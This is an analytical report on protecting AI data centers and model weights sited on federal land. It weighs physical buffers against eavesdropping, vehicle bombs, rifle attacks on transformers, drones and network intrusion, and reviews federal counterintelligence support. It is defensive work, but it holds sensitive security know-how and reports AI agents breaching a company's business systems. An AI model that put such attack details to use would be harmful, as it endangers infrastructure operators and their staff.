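Even a well-guarded site has to let people and supplies through. The transport routes that attract developers also bring outsiders close, and guards can't treat a train crew or a passing motorist as an intruder. The Energy Department told developers that Paducah was next to major railroads, a four-lane highway, an interstate and a river. Portsmouth is next to US Route 23 and has 12 miles of track connected to a Norfolk Southern main line. At Edwards, a railroad divides one parcel into sections of about 347 and 166 acres.

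They also generally cannot stop someone on private land outside the boundary from looking in. The U.S. Code's *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty* sets a maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine, a year in prison or both for taking certain photographs of Energy Department installations. On the ground, the offense applies only to people who are on the property, so a photographer with a long lens in a neighboring field would not be breaking that law. A separate provision covers photographs taken from aircraft. Both provisions apply only to installations that the President has designated for protection.

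The data center's power usually comes from outside the site as well. Edwards advertises a major electrical substation immediately outside its fence. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department pointed to 500-kilovolt transmission lines and a regional gas pipeline near the site. The department's plan for Brookhaven suggested that a new 750-megawatt gas plant on the grounds of a nearby private power station could supply the data center. In each case, an attacker might be able to cut the power without going near a federal guard.

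Building the power plant on the parcel would put the generators inside the perimeter, but a gas plant would still need fuel from a pipeline. In the spring, it was still unclear whether the Fort Bliss data center would connect to the local grid or the city's water system, according to EnergyCapitalHTX. The city utility can supply backup water to the base.

Fiber-optic cables carry the tenant's data across the boundary too. Encryption can keep someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but it doesn't help if they cut the cable. The usual defense against that is several cables on different routes, which a private site needs just as much.

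Inside the boundary, the government can set conditions for the crews that maintain these lines and can send someone to watch them work. Outside it, the utility and local police are responsible for the lines, as they would be for any other customer's. Causing serious damage to an energy facility is a federal crime regardless of whom the facility supplies.

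## What distance from the boundary protects against

A buffer is the controlled ground between a building and the nearest point an outsider can lawfully reach. A wide buffer makes some attacks much harder, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who comes in over the network or hides something in a delivery, and it offers very little protection against a missile.

| Threat | Does a wider buffer help? | What else the tenant needs |
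|---|---|---|
| Observation from the ground | Yes, except at the gate and on the roads leading to it | Screens, windowless rooms |
| Interception of stray signals | Yes, if someone looks for receivers inside the buffer | Shielding, filters, a ban on phones |
| Vehicle bombs | Yes, mostly in the first few hundred meters | Vehicle searches, barriers, stronger walls |
| Gunfire at transformers | Yes, if the transformers are inside the buffer | Solid walls, spare transformers |
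| Small drones | Partly, by giving more time | Sensors, and someone with the legal power to act |
| Remote intrusion | No | Secure software, isolated networks |
| Tampered equipment | No | Trusted suppliers, inspections |
| Missiles and long-range drones | Hardly | Air defense, spare capacity elsewhere |

### Three formulas and two sites

Three formulas show how quickly protection grows with distance. The first is for radio signals, which weaken as they spread out in open space:

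L = 20 log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)

d₁ is the shorter distance from the source, d₂ is the longer one, and L is the extra loss between them in decibels. Each 10 decibels of loss is a tenfold drop in power. Doubling the distance weakens a signal by about 6 decibels, a loss of about three-quarters of its power.

The second formula compares explosions. Engineers commonly use a quantity called scaled distance, according to the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a military handbook:

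Z = R / ∛W

The scaled distance of an explosion is Z = R/W^(1/3), where R is the distance between the explosive and the building and W is the weight of the charge. Explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure at the building, so an attacker who has to stay twice as far away needs eight times as much explosive to produce that pressure.

The third formula gives the warning time:

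t = d / v

Here, t is the time available, d is the attacker's distance from the building when someone first notices them, and v is the attacker's speed.

The distance from center to boundary differs greatly between two Energy Department sites. The department offered a 95-acre parcel at Oak Ridge, which, if square, would have its center about 310 meters from the nearest edge. Savannah River covers 310 square miles, and a circle of that area has a radius of about 16 kilometers. A drone flying at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) would cross the shorter distance in about 16 seconds and the longer one in about 13 minutes. A signal from the center would be about 34 decibels weaker at the edge of the larger site than at the edge of the smaller one, or less than 1/2,500 of the power.

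Most of this advantage depends on putting the building near the middle. The table below compares both centers with a building just inside the boundary of the larger site.

| Position of the building | Distance to the edge | Drone's flight time | Signal strength at the edge | Explosive needed at the edge for the same pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the 95-acre square | 310 m | 16 seconds | Baseline | Baseline |
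| Center of the 310-square-mile circle | 16 km | 13 minutes | 34 decibels weaker | About 137,000 times as much |
| Same circle, 100 m from the edge | 100 m | 5 seconds | 10 decibels stronger | About a thirtieth as much |

The building near the edge of the huge reservation is less protected on its exposed side than the one in the middle of the small lot. A planner could easily avoid this, since about 88 percent of the circle is more than a kilometer from the edge. But the need for roads, power lines and a separate gate may still lead planners to build near the boundary.

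Real sites also have less buffer than these shapes do. A public highway crosses the Savannah River site, so even a building near the center might be only a few kilometers from passing traffic. A state highway also crosses the Oak Ridge parcel. If that highway cut the square in half, a building in the middle of one half would be 155 meters from the road, and the drone would arrive in 8 seconds.

The size of the building also reduces the distance. An older edition of the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01*, the military's standard for protecting buildings from terrorism, measures from the controlled perimeter to the closest point of the building. A data center 300 meters on each side, in the middle of the 95-acre square, would have walls only 160 meters from the edge.

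More land helps, but distance from the boundary grows only with the square root of area. The 1,384 acres that Carlyle is negotiating for at Fort Bliss are almost 15 times the size of the Oak Ridge parcel, but if they formed a square, the center would be about 1.2 kilometers from the edge, only about four times as far as at Oak Ridge. A 3 GW complex would also fill much more of the land than a single building would.

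### Watching and listening from outside

From 310 meters away, someone with an ordinary camera and a clear view can photograph staff and see which suppliers' trucks arrive. To capture the same detail from 16 kilometers, they would need about 50 times the magnification, and trees or haze would usually obscure the view. But workers still have to enter the site somewhere, and an observer parked near the gate can record license plates and delivery trucks however far away the building is. Satellites can photograph the roof and cooling equipment regardless of who owns the ground.

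Distance also makes eavesdropping harder, but 310 meters may not be enough. A laser microphone picks up speech from the vibrations of a surface such as a window. According to RAND, the Soviet Union was using one from as far as 1,600 feet (about 490 meters) away by 1947. A hobbyist can now build a crude one for a few dollars. The risk is mainly to the offices, because server halls are noisy and seldom have windows. Holding sensitive meetings in a windowless room would be much cheaper than buying another kilometer of land.

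Computers also give off information unintentionally, through radio waves, sound and changes in their use of electricity. Security specialists call the capture of these signals a TEMPEST attack. The government calls the area in which it expects to prevent one the *inspectable space*, which NIST's glossary defines as the three-dimensional space around equipment where interception isn't practical or where someone has the legal authority to find and remove an interceptor.

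Under this definition, control of the land can substitute for distance. In an industrial park, a company's inspectable space may end at its property line, because the company can't search a van parked next door. On a federal reservation, the space can extend for miles if the government has the power to remove people from the surrounding land and is willing to use it. The space also includes the areas above and below the equipment. RAND describes how the CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up sounds from a cipher machine.

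Legal authority to search the buffer helps little unless guards use it. A small receiver hidden in a forest could stay there for months, and a larger buffer gives guards more ground to check. The narrow strip around the building probably deserves most of their attention, because the signals are strongest there.

It isn't clear how much a spy could learn from stray signals, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are. According to RAND, many experts think the signals carry too little information for an attacker to steal a file as large as a full set of model weights. The attacker might instead capture the key that decrypts the weights. In one experiment that RAND cites, researchers used equipment that cost about $3,000 to extract decryption keys from outside the room that held the computer. They were still very close to the computer, so the experiment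 is better evidence for keeping strangers out of the next room than for a buffer of several miles.

A tenant can also block the signals at the source. *Tempest / Data Security*, from the engineering association IEEE, lists three defenses: shielding, filtering and distance. A metal enclosure weakens outgoing signals by tens of decibels, so it could protect about as much as moving from the smaller site to the larger one. A tenant facing a capable intelligence agency might want both the enclosure and the larger site, since each weakens the signal further.

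The formula doesn't apply to a signal that leaves through a power cable, because the signal isn't spreading out in open space, so the tenant has to filter the cable. Distance also doesn't help if the receiver is inside the building. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could often identify a password from the sound of typing picked up by a phone's microphone, and a spy could record that sound by putting malware on an employee's phone. RAND's recommendations for stopping intelligence agencies include a ban on devices near the weights.

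### Vehicle bombs and break-ins

The 2003 edition of the Department of Defense's building standard, *UFC 4-010-01*, describes distance as the most cost-effective protection against explosives, but states that the building must also be strong enough. An ordinary building needs few extra construction measures if there is enough distance; otherwise, the owner has to pay for thicker walls and stronger windows.

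However, distance from the boundary protects against vehicle bombs only if guards search vehicles there. The Department of Defense assumed that these searches would probably find a bomb above a certain size, and it used a bomb of that size to set the distance between the perimeter and the building. If nobody searches vehicles, a driver can take the same bomb through the gate, so the useful distance is the one between the building and the nearest parking space. A tenant with its own entrance outside the base's fence would have to run the searches itself.

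The first few hundred meters provide nearly all the protection against a truck bomb. Under the US military's rule for separating stored explosives from inhabited buildings, 310 meters would be enough for several tons, although the building might still suffer some damage. The risk of a truck bomb is therefore a poor reason to prefer Savannah River to a well-planned 95-acre lot.

The military standard may not apply to a tenant's data center. It is meant to protect people, and the 2003 edition left threats to critical infrastructure to a separate manual. According to a summary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), the current version aims to limit mass casualties in inhabited buildings that the department owns, leases, occupies or controls. Few people work in a commercial data center, and the tenant owns it. The standard might cover rooms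 that the Army uses, but an AI company that wanted the same protection for its computers would probably have to ask for it in the lease or include it in the building's design.

The extra miles are more useful against people on foot. Someone running at 5 meters per second would cross 310 meters in about a minute. Someone walking 16 kilometers would need about three hours, which gives guards plenty of time to arrive if they notice the intruder near the boundary. RAND's examples of physical attacks include the fourth break-in in two years at a Chicago data facility, where robbers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. A remote federal site would be much less convenient for robbers like these. A well-trained state team might be willing to make the walk, but it would risk discovery for much longer.

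### Gunfire at transformers

A large data center can't run on grid power without transformers, which convert the electricity to a voltage the center can use. The transformers usually stand outdoors, often behind only a chain-link fence.

The best-known attack took place in April 2013 at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, near San Jose, California. The attackers cut underground communication cables, then shot at the substation more than 100 times with at least two rifles, according to VOA's *Attack Last Year on California Power Station Raises Alarm*. ASIS International reported in *Utility Attacks* (2014) that the shooting lasted nearly 19 minutes, disabled 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage. The transformers leaked cooling oil and overheated.

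The shots came through the substation's fence from about 60 yards away, according to Utility Dive. The fence had kept people out, but it had not stopped the attackers from seeing the equipment or shooting at it. The FBI thought the most likely culprit was a disgruntled former employee with a rifle, which doesn't fit easily with the reports of two weapons. The attacker was still unknown in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*.

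A buffer of several kilometers would make a repeat of Metcalf very difficult, but only if it surrounds the transformers as well as the computers. The substation just outside the fence at Edwards Air Force Base, for example, would still be exposed.

An owner can also protect transformers without buying more land. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* recommends measures such as opaque or hardened fences, protective walls and stronger cooling systems. A solid wall blocks a shooter's view of the transformers even on a small plot.

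Spare transformers may be worth the money too. In 2010, a high-voltage transformer took five to 12 months to arrive from an American manufacturer and six to 16 months from a foreign one, and some orders took well over 20 months. Most were custom designs, so an owner usually couldn't borrow one from another substation. The Congressional Research Service put factory prices at $2 million to $7.5 million each. These figures are old, but the price of a spare is small compared with the cost of waiting for a replacement. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $3 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, a six-month wait would cost about $550 million.

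After Metcalf, federal regulators approved a mandatory security standard for substations whose loss could destabilize the wider grid, generally those at 500 kilovolts or more and some between 200 and 499. Owners must assess the risks, write a security plan and have an outsider review it. A substation that supplies only a data center might not be covered, since the rest of the grid could run normally without it. In September 2016, a rifle attack on a Utah substation well below the threshold, at 69 kilovolts, reportedly left 13,000 customers without power for up to eight hours.

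### Small drones

The 13 minutes of warning in the worked example are a best case, because the warning begins when someone detects the drone, which may be long after it crosses the boundary. A circular boundary with a 16-kilometer radius is about 100 kilometers long, and few operators would put sensors along all of it. If sensors at the data center could detect a small drone from at most 2 kilometers away, the warning would be 100 seconds whether the boundary was 3 kilometers away or 16.

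Unless someone at the site is legally allowed to jam or seize the drone, guards can use the extra minutes only to move people indoors, cover sensitive equipment and look for the pilot.

A wide buffer also helps regardless of sensors, because a drone launched from outside the site has to fly farther, which uses more of its battery and may strain the radio link. But a construction worker on the site, or a driver stopped on a highway that crosses it, could launch from much closer.

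### Missiles and long-range drones

Modern militaries can attack from distances much greater than the width of any federal site. In March 2026, after a major US and Israeli assault, Iran struck Amazon's data centers. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates and that another had damaged a third building, in Bahrain, by landing near it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power.

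Kahn (2026) reported that the attack, by "drones or missiles", took the facilities offline and interrupted banking and payments. It disrupted about 60 Amazon cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

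Another 16 kilometers between the boundary and the data center would give little protection against an attacker who can send weapons into another country. A drone flying at 50 meters per second would cross that distance in a little over five minutes, and a missile traveling at 1,000 meters per second would cross it in 16 seconds. Any useful warning would have to come from military radar or satellites, long before the weapon reached the fence.

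The damage in Bahrain does suggest one benefit of a large site. A near miss can put a data center out of action, so an operator with plenty of land could spread out its buildings and power equipment to keep one explosion from disabling all of them. Backup capacity in another region would help more. In both cases, the protection comes from the distance between the targets, and the width of the land around them makes little difference.

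### Intrusion over the network

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies, according to *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

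Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. The agents reached salary records, internal messages and some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or customers' conversations, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

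A fence would not have stopped this intrusion, because nobody had to go near a building. The agents never reached the weights, so the intrusion doesn't prove that an outsider could steal them remotely. But salary data and private messages in the business records might show a foreign intelligence service which engineers have access to the weights and which of them are unhappy at work. The service could then use that information to recruit an insider who already has a badge for the guarded building.

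A company can make remote theft harder by storing its weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommends this for protection against the most capable states, except for copies that serve customers. But this isolation can fail. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified networks, which are supposed to be isolated from the internet, detected unintended communication about 300 times a year. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware, discovered over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated computers. An employee can unknowingly carry an infected device through several miles of guarded land.

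### Tampered equipment

A data center needs a constant supply of chips, cables, cooling equipment and software from outside. Equipment that has been tampered with can arrive on an ordinary truck with a legitimate driver and correct paperwork. Guards who search the truck for explosives are unlikely to notice an altered circuit board.

The Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows that guarding a site does little to stop an attack carried in by someone admitted to work there. According to a Yahoo News account cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic inside, and the mechanic brought in the malicious software on a USB device. Iran had every reason to keep strangers out of a sensitive nuclear site, but it admitted the mechanic because the plant needed maintenance. The operation also involved attacks on five suppliers.

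Attackers can tamper with systems other than the computers that hold the weights. Criminals entered the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A large AI data center depends heavily on cooling, and its cooling suppliers may have weaker security than the AI company.

To counter supply-chain attacks, RAND recommends careful sourcing, source-code audits of hardware and, against the most capable states, strict limits on who may supply it. An operator can take these measures just as well in a suburb as in the middle of the Savannah River Site. Guards at a federal site might make it harder to tamper with equipment after it arrives, but they can't undo tampering that happened at the factory.

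### How many routes need physical closeness

RAND's 2024 study gives a rough idea of how much of the problem a buffer addresses. It lists 38 routes to stealing model weights. Seven of them, or 18 percent, are forms of unauthorized physical access:

- reaching the sensitive machines directly
- leaving an infected portable device for someone to plug in
- getting at a device somewhere else, such as a laptop in a hotel room
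- defeating locks, cameras or alarms
- opening up hardware that has physical protection
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover.

RAND lists the capture of stray signals and eavesdropping separately, but both often require closeness, and adding them brings the count to nine routes. One of these involves a laptop in a hotel room, which a buffer around the data center can't protect. That leaves eight, or about a fifth of the list. Even eight may be too high, because a spy can tap a cable miles outside the fence, and a buffer won't stop soldiers who are taking over a country's data centers.

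The count is a poor measure of how much of the danger is physical, since some routes are far more likely to succeed than others. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, of which almost 12 percent involved some physical element. Most of those attackers were presumably after ordinary data and had no reason to take the risks that a foreign intelligence service might take for a frontier model. An intruder who reaches the machines can often defeat encryption by installing something that waits for a legitimate user to log in, so leaving open even one of the few physical routes could be disastrous.

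RAND warns that stronger defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for a gap in another. A company with several miles of guarded forest around its data center still has to update its software. The physical measures in RAND's summary of its recommendations concentrate on the building. They include guards, locked rooms, searches for hidden devices and, at the highest level, supervision of everyone who enters, but no minimum distance from the public. A company could take most of these measures on private land.

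The list is from May 2024, and later work has expanded it. The 2026 RAND study of secret AI methods, which lists 44 routes, notes that such methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely. A buffer around one data center does little to protect these methods.

RAND also expected the feasibility of some attacks to change, and AI agents may already be changing it. If agents keep making remote intrusion easier while sending people into a guarded building stays slow and dangerous, spies will have even less reason to approach the fence. But agents could also help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Physical access would then become more attractive to attackers, and the land around the building would matter more for security than it does now.

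## What federal counterintelligence can do for a private tenant

Counterintelligence officers deal with threats that distance doesn't stop, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service or an investor who can ask for access. Supporters of federal sites count the presence of these officers as an advantage. But each federal agency that does this work has its own clients, which don't usually include companies that rent land from the government.

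### Who does the work

| Body | Whom it mainly serves | Main tools | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence | The department and the contractors that run its sites | Threat briefings, checks on foreign visitors, employee evaluations, preliminary inquiries | 42 U.S.C. 7144b; Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities |
| Army Counterintelligence Command and Air Force Office of Special Investigations | Their own services' people, programs and bases | Briefings, investigations, sweeps for listening devices | Executive Order 12333; Defense Department directives |
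| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Companies that handle classified information | Background investigations, reviews of owners, inspections, threat reports | Executive Order 12829; 32 CFR part 117 |
| FBI | Anyone in the United States | Criminal and espionage investigations, court-approved surveillance, arrests, briefings | Executive Order 12333; federal espionage and trade-secret laws |

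The Energy Department's counterintelligence office has staff at the national laboratories and other major sites. Much of their work concerns foreign visitors. When a laboratory scientist wants to invite a researcher from abroad, officers can check the visitor's name against intelligence and police records, warn the host about subjects to avoid, and talk to the host after the visit. They also brief employees before foreign travel and look into reports of suspicious approaches.

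If an inquiry turns up signs of espionage, the FBI normally takes over. Federal law requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately when classified information may have reached a foreign power. A company's model weights are not normally classified, so their theft wouldn't trigger that duty.

The Army and Air Force counterintelligence services investigate threats to their own people and bases. Inside the United States, the FBI generally leads when the suspect is a civilian with no military job. So it would probably lead the investigation of a data center engineer suspected of spying, even if the data center were on an Army base.

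Government teams can also sweep rooms for hidden microphones, transmitters and altered wiring. They mostly sweep places where people discuss classified information, so a commercial tenant's meeting room wouldn't be a high priority.

DCSA works mainly with private companies, but a company can't sign up just because it wants help. It needs a facility clearance, which it gets roughly as follows:

1. A government agency or an already cleared company sponsors it, because it needs classified information to do a particular job.
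2. The company discloses its owners, directors, debts and other foreign ties.
3. Its senior managers obtain personal clearances.
4. DCSA decides whether foreign influence is a problem and, if so, how to contain it.
5. The company sets up a program to detect insiders, reports suspicious contacts and accepts inspections.

The Energy Department runs a similar system for its own contractors. The first step in both systems is the obstacle for a tenant, because renting land doesn't create a need for classified information.

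### What a lease brings

A company that only rents land is probably not covered by any of these agencies except the FBI, which covers everyone. The Energy Department extends its counterintelligence rules to contractors through clauses in their contracts, but it described its offer at Oak Ridge as a real estate transaction. The military services and DCSA likewise have no general duty to a commercial tenant.

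| Service | Land lease only | Facility clearance | Private land, no federal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI investigation of suspected spying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unclassified threat briefings | On request | Yes | On request |
| Classified briefings | Only for staff who have clearances | For cleared staff | Only for staff who have clearances |
| Government checks on staff | Whatever the site requires for entry | Full investigation of staff who need classified information | Only if an agency agrees to help |
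| Review of foreign owners | If the lease requires it | Yes | Only if a foreign-investment review applies |
| Sweeps for listening devices | Only by agreement | For some rooms used for classified work | From a private firm |

The clearest extra benefit of siting on federal land is the review of owners. A review like the one in the Oak Ridge request could protect a tenant from a hostile co-investor.

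If the government also rents computing in the building, its contract can add background checks for the people who work on its part. If that work is classified, the developer will need a clearance.

Amentum, the contractor in lease negotiations at Savannah River, is in a better position than most prospective tenants because it already has cleared staff who know how to report a suspicious contact. But a clearance covers only particular people and places. The AI company that eventually uses the computers and the suppliers who maintain the cooling system may have no clearances.

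Location can still help in less formal ways. Officers who watch for spies around a nuclear site may notice someone interested in the data center. A spy who recruits a data center technician might also want that technician to observe the nuclear work, so the officers have their own reason to investigate. They also probably know the local police, FBI agents and the site's security managers, contacts that a new company in an industrial park would have to develop itself.

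Federal investigators may not tell the tenant what they find. They sometimes leave a suspect in place to learn more, and they may be unable to share evidence from a secret source. The company may want to remove a suspected insider immediately while the agency wants to keep watching, and a lease doesn't determine which of them prevails.

### What AI companies can get without moving

Much of the federal help doesn't depend on where a company builds. FBI field offices brief companies about foreign spying and investigate the theft of trade secrets wherever it happens. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years, whether the server is on private land or a military base.

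President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added little counterintelligence support. It lets developers volunteer to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, and it mentions insider risk only in listing the protections that should apply to that access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* suggests that participating companies may get closer security collaboration but may also face more probing questions about their models and training data.

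A memorandum that Trump signed three days later is more useful. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the Defense and Energy Secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, which was by October 3. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
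- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors.

A company doesn't have to be on federal land to receive this help. A developer in a suburban office park could in principle receive help with vetting while a tenant at Paducah received none. The Energy Secretary might find it easier to help a tenant on department land, but the memorandum doesn't give tenants priority.

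The agencies "may" provide these services if money is available, and the memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* stresses that the effort is voluntary. The memorandum's section on partnerships doesn't name the FBI, though Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists it among the agencies meant to build closer relationships with AI companies. It is unclear which companies have joined and how much vetting help they have received.

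Federal agencies also publish warnings that any company can use. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of routing millions of requests to American models through many accounts to copy the models' abilities (Johnson, 2026, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). This copying, called distillation, requires a model's answers but not its weights, so guarding the site and vetting technicians wouldn't prevent it.

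Former officials think the government still does too little. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor to Trump, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", which he blamed on the shift of resources to counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted that recent orders on quantum computing required the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect that research, but that AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

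AI companies are hiring some of this expertise directly. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for teams that watch for risks among its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Former officers bring training and contacts but no longer have the legal power to get a warrant or search a government database, so companies still need serving officials for some of the work.

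### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Before granting a company a clearance, the government tests it for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company fails the initial test if a foreign party has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power counts even if the foreign party has never used it and holds it only indirectly.

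Companies answer ten questions on a standard form. They must disclose, for example, any foreign owner with 5 percent or more of a class of shares, foreign citizens on the board, foreign debts, and foreign customers that provide a large share of revenue. Officials also consider the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, the sensitivity of the work and any security agreements between the two governments.

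A positive answer rarely ends the matter. The government can accept one of several arrangements, depending on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minority owner with no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The company formally excludes the owner from classified information |
| Minority owner with a board seat | Security control agreement | Cleared US citizens on the board oversee security |
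| Controlling owner that keeps a voice in the business | Special security agreement | Similar oversight, with limits on access to the most sensitive information |
| Controlling owner that gives up its voice | Proxy agreement or voting trust | US citizens approved by the government run the company |

SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary behind the Portsmouth project, would have to answer yes to the first question. To get a clearance, it would probably need one of the last two arrangements. A stock market listing could reduce SoftBank's stake but might leave SoftBank in control.

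Brookfield, the developer at Paducah, is harder to classify. It is a Canadian group with large American operations and widely traded shares, and the department has not described the ownership of the entity that will hold the lease. Brookfield also invests other people's money, and in November 2025 it announced an AI infrastructure program with Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund as a founding partner. It is unclear whether any of that money will go to Paducah, so a review would need to examine the project's investors as well as Brookfield's nationality.

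The formal test may never apply to either company, because neither needs classified information to build a commercial data center. The Energy Department can set its own ownership rules in a lease. At Oak Ridge it required bidders to have majority domestic ownership and control. A SoftBank subsidiary would seem to fail that rule, yet one is developing the department's largest AI project, at Portsmouth. The department has not explained whether the Portsmouth terms are different or it found a way to satisfy the rule.

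The United States has good reasons to treat allied capital differently from Chinese capital. Japan and Canada are military allies that share intelligence with the United States, and neither has much to gain from stealing a model if theft would endanger the relationship. Both also have courts and security services that can act on an American complaint. US law also counts Canadian companies as part of the national technology and industrial base, so Canadian-owned contractors under a special security agreement can avoid an extra approval that Japanese-owned ones may need before seeing the most sensitive information.

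The government has accepted SoftBank and Brookfield, both from allied countries, as owners in sensitive industries before. Brookfield bought the nuclear reactor company Westinghouse in 2018. When SoftBank bought the phone company Sprint in 2013, it agreed to a security director on the board and a government veto over some network equipment. Those safeguards were specific and publicly known, but the public has seen no comparable terms for Portsmouth and Paducah.

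Allied ownership also doesn't ensure that an owner's employees, lenders and suppliers are trustworthy. SB Energy will operate OpenAI's buildings, so its staff and contractors may be able to reach the machines or the cooling equipment. A spy seeking the model weights would be more likely to recruit one of them than to approach SoftBank's chairman.

The department did not mention an ownership review when it announced either project. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could have examined some of the transactions, but the law requires it to keep its cases confidential. The committee has limited power over a foreign-owned company that builds something new instead of buying an American business. It can review some land purchases and leases near sensitive government property, though its regulations cover mainly listed military sites.

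A review of SB Energy's owners also wouldn't show who had invested in OpenAI, as the investor reporting in Biden's revoked order would have.

Officials also had a reason not to examine the Japanese developer too closely, since rejecting it would have damaged the trade deal that included Portsmouth. Reviewers may still have done their job properly, but outsiders cannot check because no findings have been published.

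### How well it works at the government's own sites

The national laboratories are the obvious place to look for evidence of whether having federal counterintelligence nearby is useful. Foreign spies have targeted them for decades while counterintelligence officers have tried to stop them, and the laboratories' record is mixed.

Foreign visitors are a long-standing weakness. A 1997 review of the three nuclear weapons laboratories by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Los Alamos and Sandia had obtained background checks on only about 5 percent of visitors from countries the Department of Energy considered sensitive from 1994 to 1996. The department later tightened its rules, so the figure is weak evidence of current practice, but it does show that a site with a counterintelligence program may not always use it.

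The Energy Department set up its insider threat program in 2014. In May 2023 GAO reported that the department still had not implemented seven required measures, even though independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. One cause was that the department had split responsibility for the program between its counterintelligence office and another office. GAO also found that the department had not worked out what resources the program needed.

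DCSA has also had trouble with its workload. GAO reported in 2018 that DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, couldn't conduct security reviews at about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. A tenant that got a clearance might therefore have waited a long time for a review.

Foreign recruitment has reached even Los Alamos. The private intelligence company Strider Technologies reported in *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) that at least 162 scientists who had worked at the laboratory returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one had held a high-level security clearance. Strider sells services for detecting such risks. Most of the moves were probably legal, since a scientist can take a job at home without stealing anything. But scientists still take their knowledge with them, and counterintelligence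 officers cannot remove it.

A smaller number of cases led to convictions. Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about a Chinese talent program. The court sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Lying to an employer isn't normally a federal crime, so prosecutors might not have been able to charge him if he had told the same lie to a company's own interviewer.

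The government was too slow to limit the access of Wen Ho Lee, another Los Alamos scientist suspected of spying, and then treated him too harshly, though it never proved he was a spy. In 1997 the FBI told the department that its espionage investigation no longer required leaving Lee in place, but he kept access to secrets until December 1998. Prosecutors then charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him.

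After that case, Congress expanded polygraph testing at the laboratories, and the Energy Department asked the National Research Council to study whether the tests worked. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the council considered an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. It assumed a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice, set to catch eight of the ten. About 1,598 innocent people would also fail. The share of those failing who were really spies would be:

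8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

The department would have to investigate about 200 innocent employees for every spy it caught. If the test were set to fail fewer people, only 39 innocent employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Other screening methods, including software that flags unusual behavior, have the same problem when spies are rare. Their results are more useful as a reason to look more closely than as proof.

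Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs for routine screening. Exceptions let the government test some defense and nuclear contractors for counterintelligence purposes, but a company that only rents land doesn't seem to qualify. Given the council's findings, polygraph screening might not help the company much anyway.

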